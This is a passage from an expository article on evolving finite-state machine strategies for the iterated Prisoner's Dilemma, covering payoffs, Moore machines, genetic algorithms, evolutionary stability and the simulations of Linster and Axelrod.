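# Evolving finite-state strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, from Miller's 1996 experiments to models of cyber attack and defence

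## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and strategies written as small machines

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma many times and can react to each other's earlier moves. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use it to study how cooperation can arise among players who each look only to their own score. Since the late 1980s, some of them have written strategies as finite-state machines, which are small sets of rules with a fixed number of internal states, and have evolved populations of these machines on a computer. The economist John Miller established this approach with *The Coevolution of Automata in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 1989 working paper published as a journal article in 1996. He treated the evolution of machines as a model of how players learn, and ran simulations to see when cooperation emerged. From 2014, other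 researchers reused his encoding to model attackers who adapt to a computer defence.

### The game, once and repeatedly

The name comes from a story about two accomplices whom the police question in separate cells. Each can keep silent or testify against the other. In the abstract game silence becomes "cooperate" (C) and testimony becomes "defect" (D), and both players choose at the same time. The usual scores, which Ashlock (2001), in *Evolving Finite State Automata*, uses for teaching, are these (the row player's score comes first):

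| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the opponent cooperates, a defector gets 5 and a cooperator gets 3. If the opponent defects, a defector gets 1 and a cooperator gets 0. A player gets more by defecting in both cases (defection strictly dominates cooperation), so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

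A Prisoner's Dilemma is defined by the order of its four scores, T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect against a cooperator (here 5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the sucker's payoff (0). For repeated play most researchers add a second condition, 2R > T + S, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a slightly weaker version that allows equality. Without such a condition, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other. With the usual scores, taking turns earns each player an average of 2.5 per round, which is less than the 3 they get from cooperating.

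The Prisoner's Dilemma was studied as a repeated game from the start. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a version of it one hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle into constant defection. In comments that Flood printed as a footnote, John Nash distinguished between games with a known number of rounds and games of indefinite length, and pointed out that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves.

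If both players know which round is last, both defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterwards. The second-to-last round then cannot influence the last one, so both defect there too, and the argument carries back to the first round. The argument cannot start if the players don't know which round is last. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, so that a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ = 0.9. Two players who both use Tit for Tat (cooperate first, then repeat the opponent's last move) then expect 10 × 3 = 30 points each. A player who always defects against Tit for Tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + 9 = 14.

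With the usual scores, constant defection against Tit for Tat earns more than cooperation only if δ, the probability of another round, is below 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation earns more until δ reaches 2/3. Two Tit for Tat players are therefore in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. Two players who always defect are in Nash equilibrium at any value of δ, because a single cooperative move against such an opponent only loses a point. Repetition thus makes cooperation possible but not certain, so researchers turned to evolution to see which outcome a population would reach.

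### Moore machines

A strategy for the repeated game has to supply a move after every possible history. A Moore machine does this with very little apparatus. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines it by four parts:

- a finite set of internal states;
- one of these states as the starting state;
- an output rule, which gives a move for each state;
- a transition rule, which gives the next state for each combination of current state and opponent's move.

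The transition rule omits the machine's own last move because the current state already determines it. The table below shows four strategies that recur throughout this research. Each machine starts in state A.

| Machine | State | Move | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | A | D | A | A |
| Tit for Tat | A | C | A | B |
| | B | D | A | B |
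| Grim | A | C | A | B |
| | B | D | B | B |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | A | C | A | B |
| | B | D | B | A |

Grim cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. Its state B is an absorbing state, meaning that the machine never leaves it. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good score (5 or 3) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0). The last three machines have the same first row and differ only in their transitions from state B. Tit for Tat returns to cooperation when the opponent cooperates. Win-stay, lose-shift returns when the opponent defects, and Grim never returns. Longer punishments need more states. As Rubinstein notes, a machine that answers a defection with exactly three rounds of defection and then cooperates again needs at least four states.

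### A match, and why it must repeat itself

Take a fifth machine, the alternator, which cooperates in state A, defects in state B, and moves to the other state after every round whatever the opponent does. Against Tit for Tat the match goes like this:

| Round | Tit for Tat: state and move | Alternator: state and move | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | A, C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | A, C | B, D | 0, 5 |
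| 3 | B, D | A, C | 5, 0 |
| 4 | A, C | B, D | 0, 5 |

In round 4 the two machines are in the same pair of states as in round 2. Each pair of states determines both moves and the next pair of states, so the play in rounds 2 and 3 repeats forever. Over 101 rounds each machine scores 3 + 50 × 5 = 253 points. As the game goes on, the opening round matters less and each machine's average approaches 2.5 points per round.

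The same holds for any two machines. If one has m states and the other n, there are only m × n pairs of states, so at least one pair must occur twice in the first m × n + 1 rounds. From that pair's first occurrence onward, play repeats in a cycle of at most m × n rounds. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, proves that for any number of players the cycle is never longer than the product of the machines' sizes. A match can use up every pair. When Grim plays the alternator, the two machines pass through all four combinations in rounds 1 to 4, and the first repetition comes in round 5.

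Rubinstein accordingly defines a player's score in an endless match as the average over the cycle. A computer needs no sampling to find it. It plays the match until a pair of states recurs, then averages the rounds in between. Applied to the five machines so far, the method gives these long-run averages for the machine in each row against the machine in each column:

| | Always Defect | Tit for Tat | Grim | Win-stay, lose-shift | Alternator |
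|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Grim** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| **Alternator** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 |

All this assumes that the machines make no mistakes. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, defines two kinds of error. In an implementation error, the machine makes the opposite move to the one its state prescribes. In a perception error, the machine makes the right move but records the opposite of the opponent's move, so it may enter the wrong state. If one of two Tit for Tat machines defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in the round after that, and they keep alternating defections until another error occurs. A single misread move sets off the same sequence. With errors, the pairs of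 states no longer follow each other in a fixed order, so researchers compute the long-run score from the probability of each pair. Ioannou and others later measured how such errors affect cooperation in evolving populations.

### The genetic algorithm

A machine's table is easily written as a string of bits, which a computer can copy, cut and alter. In a two-state machine, each state can take three bits. The first is the move (1 for cooperate, 0 for defect). The second and third are the next state (0 for A, 1 for B) after the opponent cooperates and after the opponent defects. If every machine starts in A, six bits describe it completely. Tit for Tat becomes 101001, Grim 101011, and win-stay, lose-shift 101010. Miller's strings used the same principle with more states.

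A genetic algorithm is a search method, devised by the computer scientist John Holland, that improves a population of such strings over many generations. The initial population is usually random. Suppose it contains four strings.

Each machine plays each of the others, and its total score is its fitness, which determines how likely it is to leave copies. The totals follow from the table of averages above.

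| Machine | String | Total against the other three | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 101011 | 7 | 32% |
| Tit for Tat | 101001 | 6.5 | 30% |
| Always Defect | 000000 | 5 | 23% |
| Alternator | 111000 | 3.5 | 16% |

In the selection step, the program draws parents for the next generation at random, and individuals with better scores are more likely to be drawn. In the most common version, "roulette-wheel" selection, an individual's chance of being drawn equals its share of the points, shown in the last column. The political scientist Axelrod (1987), in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead gave an individual with an average score one mating and an individual one standard deviation above the average two.

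In crossover, the program pairs the parents at random, cuts both strings at the same place and swaps the ends. Suppose it pairs Grim with Always Defect and cuts after the third bit. The parents 101|011 and 000|000 then produce 101000 and 000011. The first child is a new strategy that cooperates until the other player defects, defects for one round in response, and then goes back to cooperating whatever happens. The second child's state B differs from that of Always Defect, but it still always defects because it never leaves state A. Researchers call the states that a machine can reach from its starting state accessible states. Changes to the other states don't affect play.

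**Mutation.** Finally, the program flips a few bits at random. Flipping the last bit of 101000 gives Tit for Tat, and flipping the fifth gives win-stay, lose-shift. A flip can also make a strategy much worse. Changing the first bit of Tit for Tat gives 001001, a machine that defects in both states.

The new strings replace the old population, and the program returns to scoring. The procedure needs only a score for each string, not an analysis of the game. The layout of the string matters, though, because crossover tends to preserve bits that are close together. Ashlock distinguishes a layout that keeps the bits of each state together from one that puts all the moves first and all the transitions after them. Which layout works better depends on the problem.

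In the example each machine's score came from playing the other members of the same population. Researchers call this coevolution, since every strategy's opponents are evolving too. The alternative is to use the same set of opponents in every generation. Axelrod ran both kinds of experiment, first with eight strategies from an earlier computer tournament as the fixed opponents and then with the population playing against itself. Against fixed opponents a string's score never changes, and the algorithm searches for the best strategy against those opponents. Under coevolution a string's score depends on which other strategies are in the population. Always Defect averages 5/3 per match in the population above, mostly because of the alternator. Without the alternator its average drops to 1, while Tit for Tat and Grim each average 2. A strategy that does well in one generation can therefore change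 the population in ways that lower its own score later, and the best score in the population need not rise over time.

### When a population stays put

Because coevolution has no fixed target, researchers ask whether a population, once it has settled on some strategy, will stay with it. Nash equilibrium gives part of the answer, since a strategy that is not a best reply to itself invites its own replacement. Biologists use a stricter test. Write E(s, t) for the score of strategy s against strategy t. Then s is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every other strategy t, one of two conditions holds:

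- E(s, s) > E(t, s), so that a rare mutant t does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- E(s, s) = E(t, s) and E(s, t) > E(t, t), so that the mutant ties against the residents but does worse as soon as mutants begin to meet.

Win-stay, lose-shift fails this test under the usual scores. The table of averages shows that Always Defect gets 3 against it, exactly what win-stay, lose-shift gets against itself, so the first condition fails. The second fails too, because win-stay, lose-shift gets 0.5 against Always Defect, and Always Defect gets 1 against its own kind. With any chance that the match ends, the invader does strictly better from the outset, since its 5 comes in the first round. (A slightly lower temptation payoff would reverse the result.)

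Tit for Tat fails less directly. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, use the example of Always Cooperate. In a population of Tit for Tat players nobody ever defects, so a newcomer that cooperates unconditionally scores the same as everyone else. It is a neutral mutant, which selection neither favours nor removes, and it may spread by chance. Always Defect cannot invade pure Tit for Tat when matches are long, but it can exploit the unconditional cooperators. With long-run averages, a rare defector scores 5 against them and 1 against Tit for Tat, while the residents score 3, so defection does better once Always Cooperate makes up more than half of the population. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. It can happen in simulations with finite populations, because random copying lets neutral mutants drift.

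### Why researchers chose machines

The full set of strategies for a repeated game is too large for an evolutionary search to manage. Neyman estimates that writing down the number of strategies for a hundred-round Prisoner's Dilemma would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. Axelrod reduced the set by letting strategies depend only on the last three rounds. Three rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and six more entries cover the opening, so a string of 70 Cs and Ds defines a strategy and there are 2^70 possible strategies. This set is still vast, but it leaves out simple rules that depend on anything older, such as a trigger that an early defection sets off permanently.

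Machines can express triggers and can count. They also limit memory differently, since a machine keeps nothing of the past except its current state. Linster, in *Evolutionary stability in the infinitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, says machines appeal to economists for two reasons. They capture bounded rationality, the idea that real decision makers have limited powers of reasoning, and they make the complexity of a strategy measurable. The usual measure is the number of states. García and van Veelen report that, with enough states, finite-state machines can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as one likes. Rubinstein, who did much to bring machines into game theory, was more guarded. He thought that describing a player as a machine had an artificial element and was reasonable mainly because economists had no better-established tool.

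After a run, the researcher can also write out a surviving string as a table, remove the states that the machine cannot reach, and see what the strategy does. Removing these states is necessary because different strings often encode the same behaviour. For example, the 64 six-bit strings encode only 26 distinct strategies, because 20 of them always defect and another 20 always cooperate.

Even after the tidying, state counts can be misleading. Ashlock mostly works with Mealy machines, in which the move depends on the opponent's latest move as well as on the state. Tit for Tat needs only one state as a Mealy machine, but two as a Moore machine. The number of states also doesn't determine how many past rounds a strategy depends on. *Memory depth of finite state machine strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Gaffney, Harper and Knight, 2019) describes a two-state Mealy machine that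 cooperates unconditionally in one state, copies the opponent's move in the other, and changes state whenever the opponent cooperates. Its response to a defection depends on which state it is in. After a long run of mutual cooperation, no fixed number of recent rounds is enough to work out that state, so the response can depend on the entire history of the match.

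## 1981 to 1992: what game theory proved about machines as players

Before economists began to evolve machines, game theorists asked which machines two rational players would pick if each had to choose one to play for them. The idea came from Robert Aumann, whose 1981 survey of repeated games mentioned two ways to model a player of limited reasoning. The player can be a finite automaton, or it can have bounded recall, so that each move depends only on the last few rounds, as in Axelrod's strings. Neyman later compared the two models. Automata can do everything that bounded recall can, because a strategy that looks back m rounds fits into a machine with 4^m states. Thomas Marschak and C. B. McGuire had already suggested automata as models of economic decision makers in unpublished notes of 1971.

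Later work took two directions, which *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) distinguishes by what determines a machine's size. Neyman and his successors fixed a maximum number of states in advance. Rubinstein let players choose machines of any size, but assumed that they prefer the smaller of two machines that score equally well.

### Too few states to count the rounds

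In a match of known length, the argument for constant defection starts from the last round, so a machine can act on it only if it can tell when it has reached that round. Neyman built on this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). He kept the standard assumptions that players are selfish and know everything about the game, and added only a limit on the complexity of their strategies.

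This example uses the scores from Linster's *Essays on Cooperation and Competition* (1990), where the temptation is 4 instead of 5 and the other scores are still 3, 1 and 0. In a four-round match against Grim, a player's total depends on when it first defects.

| First defection | Moves | Total against Grim | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | C C C C | 12 | 1 |
| Round 4 | C C C D | 13 | 4 |
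| Round 3 | C C D D | 11 | 3 |
| Round 2 | C D D D | 9 | 2 |
| Round 1 | D D D D | 7 | 1 |

Against Grim, only waiting until round 4 to defect beats steady cooperation, and it takes four states. Grim cooperates in the first three rounds, so the deviating machine sees the same move each time. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same cooperating states and never defect. It therefore needs three separate cooperating states and a fourth that defects. If neither player may use more than three states, neither can improve on 12, so two Grim machines are in Nash equilibrium. By the same reasoning, they are in equilibrium in a hundred-round match if each player is limited to 99 states.

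Linster objected to this explanation on the grounds that the limit on states is arbitrary and comes from outside the game, and that inability to count to a hundred is almost certainly not why people cooperate early in a hundred-round match.

Neyman's theorem goes further than the counting example and covers machines with more states than there are rounds. Let T be the number of rounds. For any whole number k, if the match is long enough and both size limits lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in which the average scores come within 1/k of full cooperation. For k = 2 and a match of 10,000 rounds (assuming this is long enough), the range runs from 100 states to 100 million. Players in this equilibrium choose at random among several machines. According to Linster, the intuition is that they use up states keeping track of what the other player does.

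The result fails once the permitted size of both machines grows exponentially with the number of rounds, at a fast enough rate. Neyman shows that the equilibria are then those of the unrestricted game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means constant defection. His later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the positive result to two-person games in general and requires only one of the two machines to stay below exponential size.

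### Why a pair of Tit for Tat machines fails

Rubinstein's players play an endless match, with no limit on the number of states in their machines. They care first about their average score and only then about the size of their machine. Rubinstein describes this as a very small fee, paid every round for each state in the machine, whether or not the machine uses it.

When both players use Tit for Tat, each cooperates in every round and averages 3, and neither machine ever enters its defecting state. Either player can delete that state, leaving Always Cooperate, which still earns 3 but has one state instead of two, so the pair is not an equilibrium. If one player does so, the other does best to switch to Always Defect, which earns 4 per round with a single state, and the first player must then defect as well. A pair of Grim machines fails for the same reason. The threat that sustains cooperation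 requires an extra state, and neither player ever carries it out. Rubinstein compares this with institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

A threat can survive if it relies on states that the machine uses anyway. In the following pair, the simplest case of Rubinstein's construction, the machines take turns exploiting each other.

| Machine | State | Move | Next state if opponent cooperates | Next state if opponent defects |
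|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | A (start) | D | B | A |
| | B | C | A | A |
| Second player | A (start) | C | B | B |
| | B | D | A | B |

The first player scores 4 in odd rounds and 0 in even ones, the second player does the reverse, and both average 2. If either defects when it is its turn to score 0, the other stays in its defecting state until the deviator cooperates. Defecting forever brings an average of 1, and no one-state machine averages more than 1.5 against either of these machines, so neither player has a reason to change machines.

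The same logic limits which pairs of machines can form an equilibrium. A player facing a machine with m states needs at most m states, because it needs only one best move for each of the opponent's states. The two machines in an equilibrium therefore have the same number of states. Neither visits a state twice within a cycle, since a player could otherwise cut out the rounds between the visits and save states without losing points.

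The players must also change their moves at the same time. If one cooperates in two consecutive rounds while the other cooperates in one and defects in the next, the first player is using its second state only to count rounds. It could drop that state and tell which round it is from the opponent's change of move. Within a cycle, then, the players either match each other's moves throughout or make opposite moves throughout.

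Rubinstein's 1986 model let players replace their machines at any point. Under that rule cooperation cannot last, because players drop a punishing state that they use only in the opening rounds once it becomes useless. Rubinstein also proved that any cycle containing mutual cooperation gives one player a profitable deviation. The only remaining outcomes are that both players always defect, or that they take turns exploiting each other in proportions that give each an average payoff above 1.

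Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analysed players who choose a machine once, before the match. This makes cooperation possible again, provided that the machines open with a punishment. For example, two win-stay, lose-shift machines that start in their defecting state both defect in round 1, then move to their cooperating state and stay there. They use both states and average 3 per round. A player who switches to a one-state machine does worse. Always Cooperate never gets the other machine out of its defecting state and scores 0, while Always Defect gets 1 and 4 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. With a temptation payoff of 5, Always Defect would also average 3, so the machines would need a longer opening punishment. The general construction therefore starts with many rounds of mutual defection, and any later deviation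 sends the machines back to the beginning.

Without a cost for states, game theory's "folk theorem" says that any pair of average scores the players can reach together is an equilibrium outcome of an endless match, provided each player gets at least 1, the score a player can always secure by defecting. The preference for small machines reduces these outcomes to two lines. One runs from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and the other, along which the players take turns exploiting each other, runs from (1, 3) to (3, 1). For example, a match that alternates between mutual cooperation and exploitation of the second player gives averages of 3.5 and 1.5, which the folk theorem permits but which lie on neither line. Rubinstein and Abreu called the change a "striking discontinuity" because even an arbitrarily small cost causes it.

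Hernández and Solan found that the result is less robust than it looks. When they gave each state a small positive cost and let players choose at random among machines, every average of the game's payoffs that gives both players more than 1 became possible in equilibrium again. In their equilibrium, a machine reuses some of its early states for the regular play that follows. The opponent doesn't know which states are reused, so it cannot safely exploit them.

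### What counts as complexity

Counting a machine's states does not measure the work of monitoring its opponent. A machine that moves to the same next state whatever the opponent does has less to do than one that must distinguish cooperation from defection. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, proposed a measure that accounts for a machine's transitions as well as its states. According to Ioannou's summary of their theorem, machines under this measure play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only Always Defect.

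The cooperative pair above shows why. Once both machines have reached the cooperating state, neither sees another defection, so the transition that answers a defection is never used. A player can replace it with one that cooperates regardless, which makes the machine less complex because it no longer monitors its opponent. Turn-taking collapses in the same way, because neither player ever refuses its turn, so the reaction to a refusal can also be removed. Against a machine that doesn't react to its opponent's moves, defection carries no risk and is the best reply in every round. Whether cooperation survives rational choice among machines therefore depends on how the modeller defines complexity, and the Prisoner's Dilemma itself provides no basis for choosing a definition.

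### Stability against mutants

These results concern players who choose deliberately. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum asked in 1987 whether any strategy could hold a whole population, and proved that no pure strategy, meaning one without random choices, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated game when future rounds matter enough. Linster describes the mixture of mutants that they used against Tit for Tat. Suspicious Tit for Tat defects first and then copies its opponent. Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row. The long-run averages, again with a temptation of 4, are these:

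| | Tit for Tat | Suspicious Tit for Tat | Tit for Two Tats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Suspicious Tit for Tat** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Tit for Two Tats** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When the suspicious newcomer defects in round 1, Tit for Tat defects in round 2, and the two then take turns defecting for the rest of the match. Tit for Two Tats ignores the first defection, so both players cooperate from round 2 onward. In a population of Tit for Tat players with a few of both mutants, Tit for Two Tats therefore scores slightly more than Tit for Tat and spreads.

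The method works against any resident strategy, including Always Defect. When all players use the same strategy, some moves never occur, so the players' responses to those moves are never tested. One mutant can differ from the residents only in such a response, so it scores the same as they do. A second mutant can then make the missing move and reward the first for responding differently. For example, Suspicious Tit for Tat behaves exactly like Always Defect in a population of defectors, but if a few Tit for Tat players arrive, it averages 2 against them, while Always Defect averages only 1.

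Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware extended the result in 1989 by proving that in an evolutionarily stable mixture of strategies, every possible sequence of moves must occur with some probability, which rules out any mixture of finitely many strategies. Boyd and Lorberbaum themselves pointed out that mutation will not produce every conceivable strategy, so reciprocity might flourish in practice. Later theorists proved the stronger claim that every equilibrium can be undermined by some sequence of mutants.

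Since no machine passes the strict test, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson proposed a weaker one in 1992. A machine is stable if no mutant has an advantage over it, and the number of states counts only when all the scores are tied. Tit for Tat fails even this test, because Always Cooperate ties with it on every score and has one state fewer. Always Defect also fails, because a few Grim machines can invade a population of defectors. Against the defectors they average 1, as the defectors do, since the loss in the opening round vanishes in the long run. Against each other they average 3. Their opening cooperation is a signal that distinguishes them from the defectors, an effect that Arthur Robson had called a "secret handshake". Similar mutants can invade any population that earns less than full cooperation, so the stable machines all earn 3. Win-stay, lose-shift with a defecting start passes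 the test.

Oscar Volij reached the opposite conclusion in 2002. He applied the ordinary definition of evolutionary stability to players who care first about average score and then about complexity, and found, as Ioannou reports, that Always Defect is the only stable strategy. The results differ because complexity is considered at different points. In Volij's setting, a Grim mutant that meets a resident defector is worse off than the defector, because both average 1 but Grim uses two states instead of one. The mutant is therefore rejected before its good results against other Grim machines are considered, whereas Binmore and Samuelson consider those results before complexity.

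If mutants make up a share ε of the population and a second state lowers a machine's payoff by c, a Grim mutant gains about 2ε from meeting other Grim mutants and loses c. Binmore and Samuelson in effect treat c as negligible beside ε, and Volij treats ε as negligible beside c. The strict definition also rules out every cooperative machine. When a machine plays a copy of itself, both are always in the same state, so each state only receives one of the opponent's two possible moves. A mutant that changes the transition for the other move has the same size and the same scores, so the resident cannot drive it out. Always Defect is exempt because it has only one state, and so no transition to change.

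### Linster's simulations with two-state machines

Most of these stability results deal with a single invasion. Linster wanted to see what happens when mutants keep arriving. He took all 26 machines with one or two states and computed their average scores against each other, with a temptation payoff of 4. In each generation he multiplied a machine's share of the population by its average score and divided by the population's average score. A machine with a 10% share that scored 3 while the population averaged 2.5 would grow to 12%. There was no crossover, and the population was infinitely large, so no machine could spread by luck. Some of his code came from a program by Miller.

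Linster compared two rules for mutation. Under uniform mutation, every machine could turn into every other with the same probability, 0.0001 per generation. He found this unsatisfying because rules of thumb ought to change into similar rules. His alternative treated a machine as a physical device made of transmitters and wires, in which a mutation could break one wire or swap the two signals. These mutations could make machines simpler but not more complex, so a complex machine could persist only if its payoff made up for the copies it lost to mutation.

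In other runs he let mutants enter in groups of 1% of the population, as if they had developed on an island and then crossed a land bridge. Finally, he added explicit costs, with a bonus for one-state machines or a penalty for each wire. (Teck-Hua Ho later put processing costs of a similar kind into a coevolving population.)

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| No mutation | Only the five machines that never defect first survive; Tit for Tat averages 16% |
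| Uniform mutation | The same machines do well, but Tit for Tat's share falls and that of Always Cooperate rises |
| Broken wires | Grim reaches about 57% |
| Groups, uniform mutation | Grim has about 60%, Tit for Tat about 15% |
| Groups, broken wires | Only Grim and Always Cooperate survive, the latter with 24% |
| One-state bonus of 0.05 | Always Defect nearly takes over, then Grim returns and the cycle restarts |
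| One-state bonus of 0.1 | Always Defect takes over for good |
| Penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 per wire | Cycles if the penalty is small, Always Defect if it is large enough |

The runs without costs started from a hundred random mixtures and lasted a thousand generations each. The runs with groups of mutants were single runs of 30,000 generations, and the runs with costs started from equal shares and lasted 5,000. The runs with mutants or costs are therefore better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

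Grim beat Tit for Tat in these runs because it takes advantage of weak opponents. Tit for Tat copies its opponent, so it can never come out ahead in a match. Against the alternator, Tit for Tat averages 2, while Grim defects permanently after the first betrayal and averages 2.5. Of the 24 other machines, Grim earns more than Tit for Tat against fifteen and less against two. Mutation keeps bringing such opponents back, so Grim gains a little from them in every generation, whereas without mutation they soon disappear and the difference stops mattering. The broken-wire rule also favours Grim, which is one of the simplest two-state machines and gains numbers when other cooperative machines break down.

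Always Cooperate survived alongside Grim, although any defector can exploit it. Linster called Grim an "enforcer" that keeps defectors rare. As in a population of Tit for Tat players, Always Defect can spread only once unconditional cooperators are common enough, which means more than two thirds of the population when the temptation is 4. A bonus for having one state pushes Always Cooperate's share up towards that threshold, which explains both the cycles and the final collapse under the larger bonus. The outcome here therefore depends on the size of the penalty for extra states, which the proofs treat as vanishingly small.

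Repeated mutation also broke up a group of machines that Binmore and Samuelson had found to be stable together. One of them is win-stay, lose-shift with a defecting start. Grim averages only 2.5 in a population made up of this machine alone, while the residents average 3. But the other machines in the group earn as much as the residents, so they can drift in. Grim averages 3 against two of them and 4 against the third, so each failed invasion makes it a little easier for the next Grim mutants to enter.

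The mutation rule mattered as much as the costs in another set of simulations. Linster began with Grim and Always Defect and added machines that tolerate two, three or more defections before they defect for ever. When machines mutated mostly into similar ones and future rounds counted for enough, the population moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. Grim drove out the defectors, more tolerant machines drifted in because nobody was defecting, and Always Defect then exploited them. When every machine could mutate into every other at the same rate, Always Defect won and the cycling stopped.

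Linster did not conclude that Grim is the best strategy in general. A nearly identical strategy had finished 52nd of 63 in Axelrod's tournament, where opponents could defect once to test a player and then return to cooperation. Machines with two states cannot do this, so Grim rarely lost points by being unforgiving. Linster also excluded mistakes within a match, because a single mistake between two Grim machines turns permanent cooperation into permanent defection, and the long-run average payoff drops from 3 to 1 however rare mistakes are.

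## 1987 to 1996: Axelrod's and Miller's experiments with evolving strategies

Linster had only 26 machines, so he could follow them all at once. With a longer memory or more states, there are too many strategies to list, and a researcher has to search among them. In 1987, Axelrod became the first to use a genetic algorithm for this search in a game. A year later, Miller applied the same algorithm to finite-state machines in a chapter of his doctoral dissertation.

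### The tournaments behind the 1987 experiment

Axelrod built his experiment on two computer tournaments, whose results he had published in 1980. For the first, game theorists submitted 14 programs to play the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. These programs and one that moved at random all played one another. One of the more intricate entries modelled its opponent as a Markov process, in which the chances for the next move depend only on the present situation, and used Bayesian inference to choose the best long-run reply. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, had the highest average score. Axelrod circulated the results and asked for new entries. He received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. Anatol Rapoport, who had won the first tournament with Tit for Tat, submitted it again and won the second.

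Axelrod then used the second tournament as the environment in which strategies evolved. He found that eight of the entries could represent the rest, because a strategy's scores against these eight accounted for 98% of the variance in the tournament scores. He defined a strategy's fitness as a weighted average of its scores against the eight, with the weights chosen to match the full field as closely as possible, so fitness estimated how well a new strategy would have done in the tournament.

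### Seventy genes for three rounds of memory

Axelrod's strings hold one gene, a C or a D, for each of the 64 possible histories of the last three rounds. He labels the four possible outcomes of a round by the player's own score: R for mutual cooperation, S when only the opponent defects, T when only the player defects, and P for mutual defection. Three letters give a history, with the latest round last, so RRS means two rounds of mutual cooperation and then a defection by the opponent alone. Tit for Tat has a C in the 32 places whose history ends in R or T, where the opponent has just cooperated, and a D in the other 32.

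The history is incomplete in the first three rounds, so six more genes encode each player's moves in three imaginary rounds before the match. If all six genes are C, the strategy starts as if both players had cooperated for three rounds, and looks up the gene for RRR. From the fourth move on, it uses only real rounds.

Each run started from 20 random strings. Every strategy played a match of 151 moves, the average length in the tournament, against each of the eight representatives, which came to about 24,000 moves per generation. A string whose score was one standard deviation below the average got no matings. The offspring of ten matings, two from each, then replaced the whole population. On average, a string went through one crossover and half a mutation per generation, so any gene had about a 0.7% chance of changing. A run lasted 50 generations, so it tested at most 1,000 of the roughly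 10^21 possible strings. Axelrod ran the experiment forty times under identical conditions.

### What evolved against the fixed opponents

In most runs the typical strategy ended up about as good as Tit for Tat, which scores 428 points on this measure (steady mutual cooperation for 151 moves would bring 453). The evolved strategies also behaved like Tit for Tat. They made the same choice as Tit for Tat 95% of the time, cooperated almost fully with seven of the eight representatives, and did badly only against the eighth, a program called ADJUSTER that varied its rate of defection to find out how much it could get away with. Five responses appeared in the great majority of the evolved strings:

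| Last three rounds | Response | Axelrod's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | C | Don't rock the boat |
| RRS | D | Be provocable |
| TSR | C | Accept an apology |
| SRR | C | Forget |
| PPP | D | Accept a rut |

Nobody had put Tit for Tat into the starting population, so the algorithm had assembled these responses from random strings.

In eleven of the forty runs the median strategy did substantially better than Tit for Tat, which for Axelrod meant scoring at least 450 points. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the opponent's reaction to decide how to continue. With most of the representatives they then made up for the defection and settled into mutual cooperation. They exploited one representative, but as a result cooperated somewhat less with two of the others. No program in the tournament had told opponents apart in this way without losing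 more than it gained, and the tournament's main lesson had been that a strategy should never defect first.

Axelrod did not regard these strategies as better than Tit for Tat in general, because they were adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions. If each opponent's share had depended on its score, the exploited representative would have become rarer, and the strategies that exploited it would have lost their advantage.

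The forty repetitions also showed that evolution can get stuck at a local maximum, which in this environment was reciprocity. Axelrod had not expected anything to do much better than Tit for Tat, and a population of reciprocators does find it hard to improve. A mutation that adds a defection on the first move loses points immediately unless the string already contains genes that exploit the opponent's reaction, so selection removes the mutation before such genes can develop. A researcher who had run the simulation only once would probably have taken reciprocity for the best solution.

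Some of what evolved was arbitrary. The six genes for the invented history usually became uniform across the population early in a run, but their values differed between runs. Which history a population adopted mattered little, as long as all its members shared it and the rest of the string could adapt to it. Genes for histories that hardly ever came up could also spread, because successful ancestors happened to carry them.

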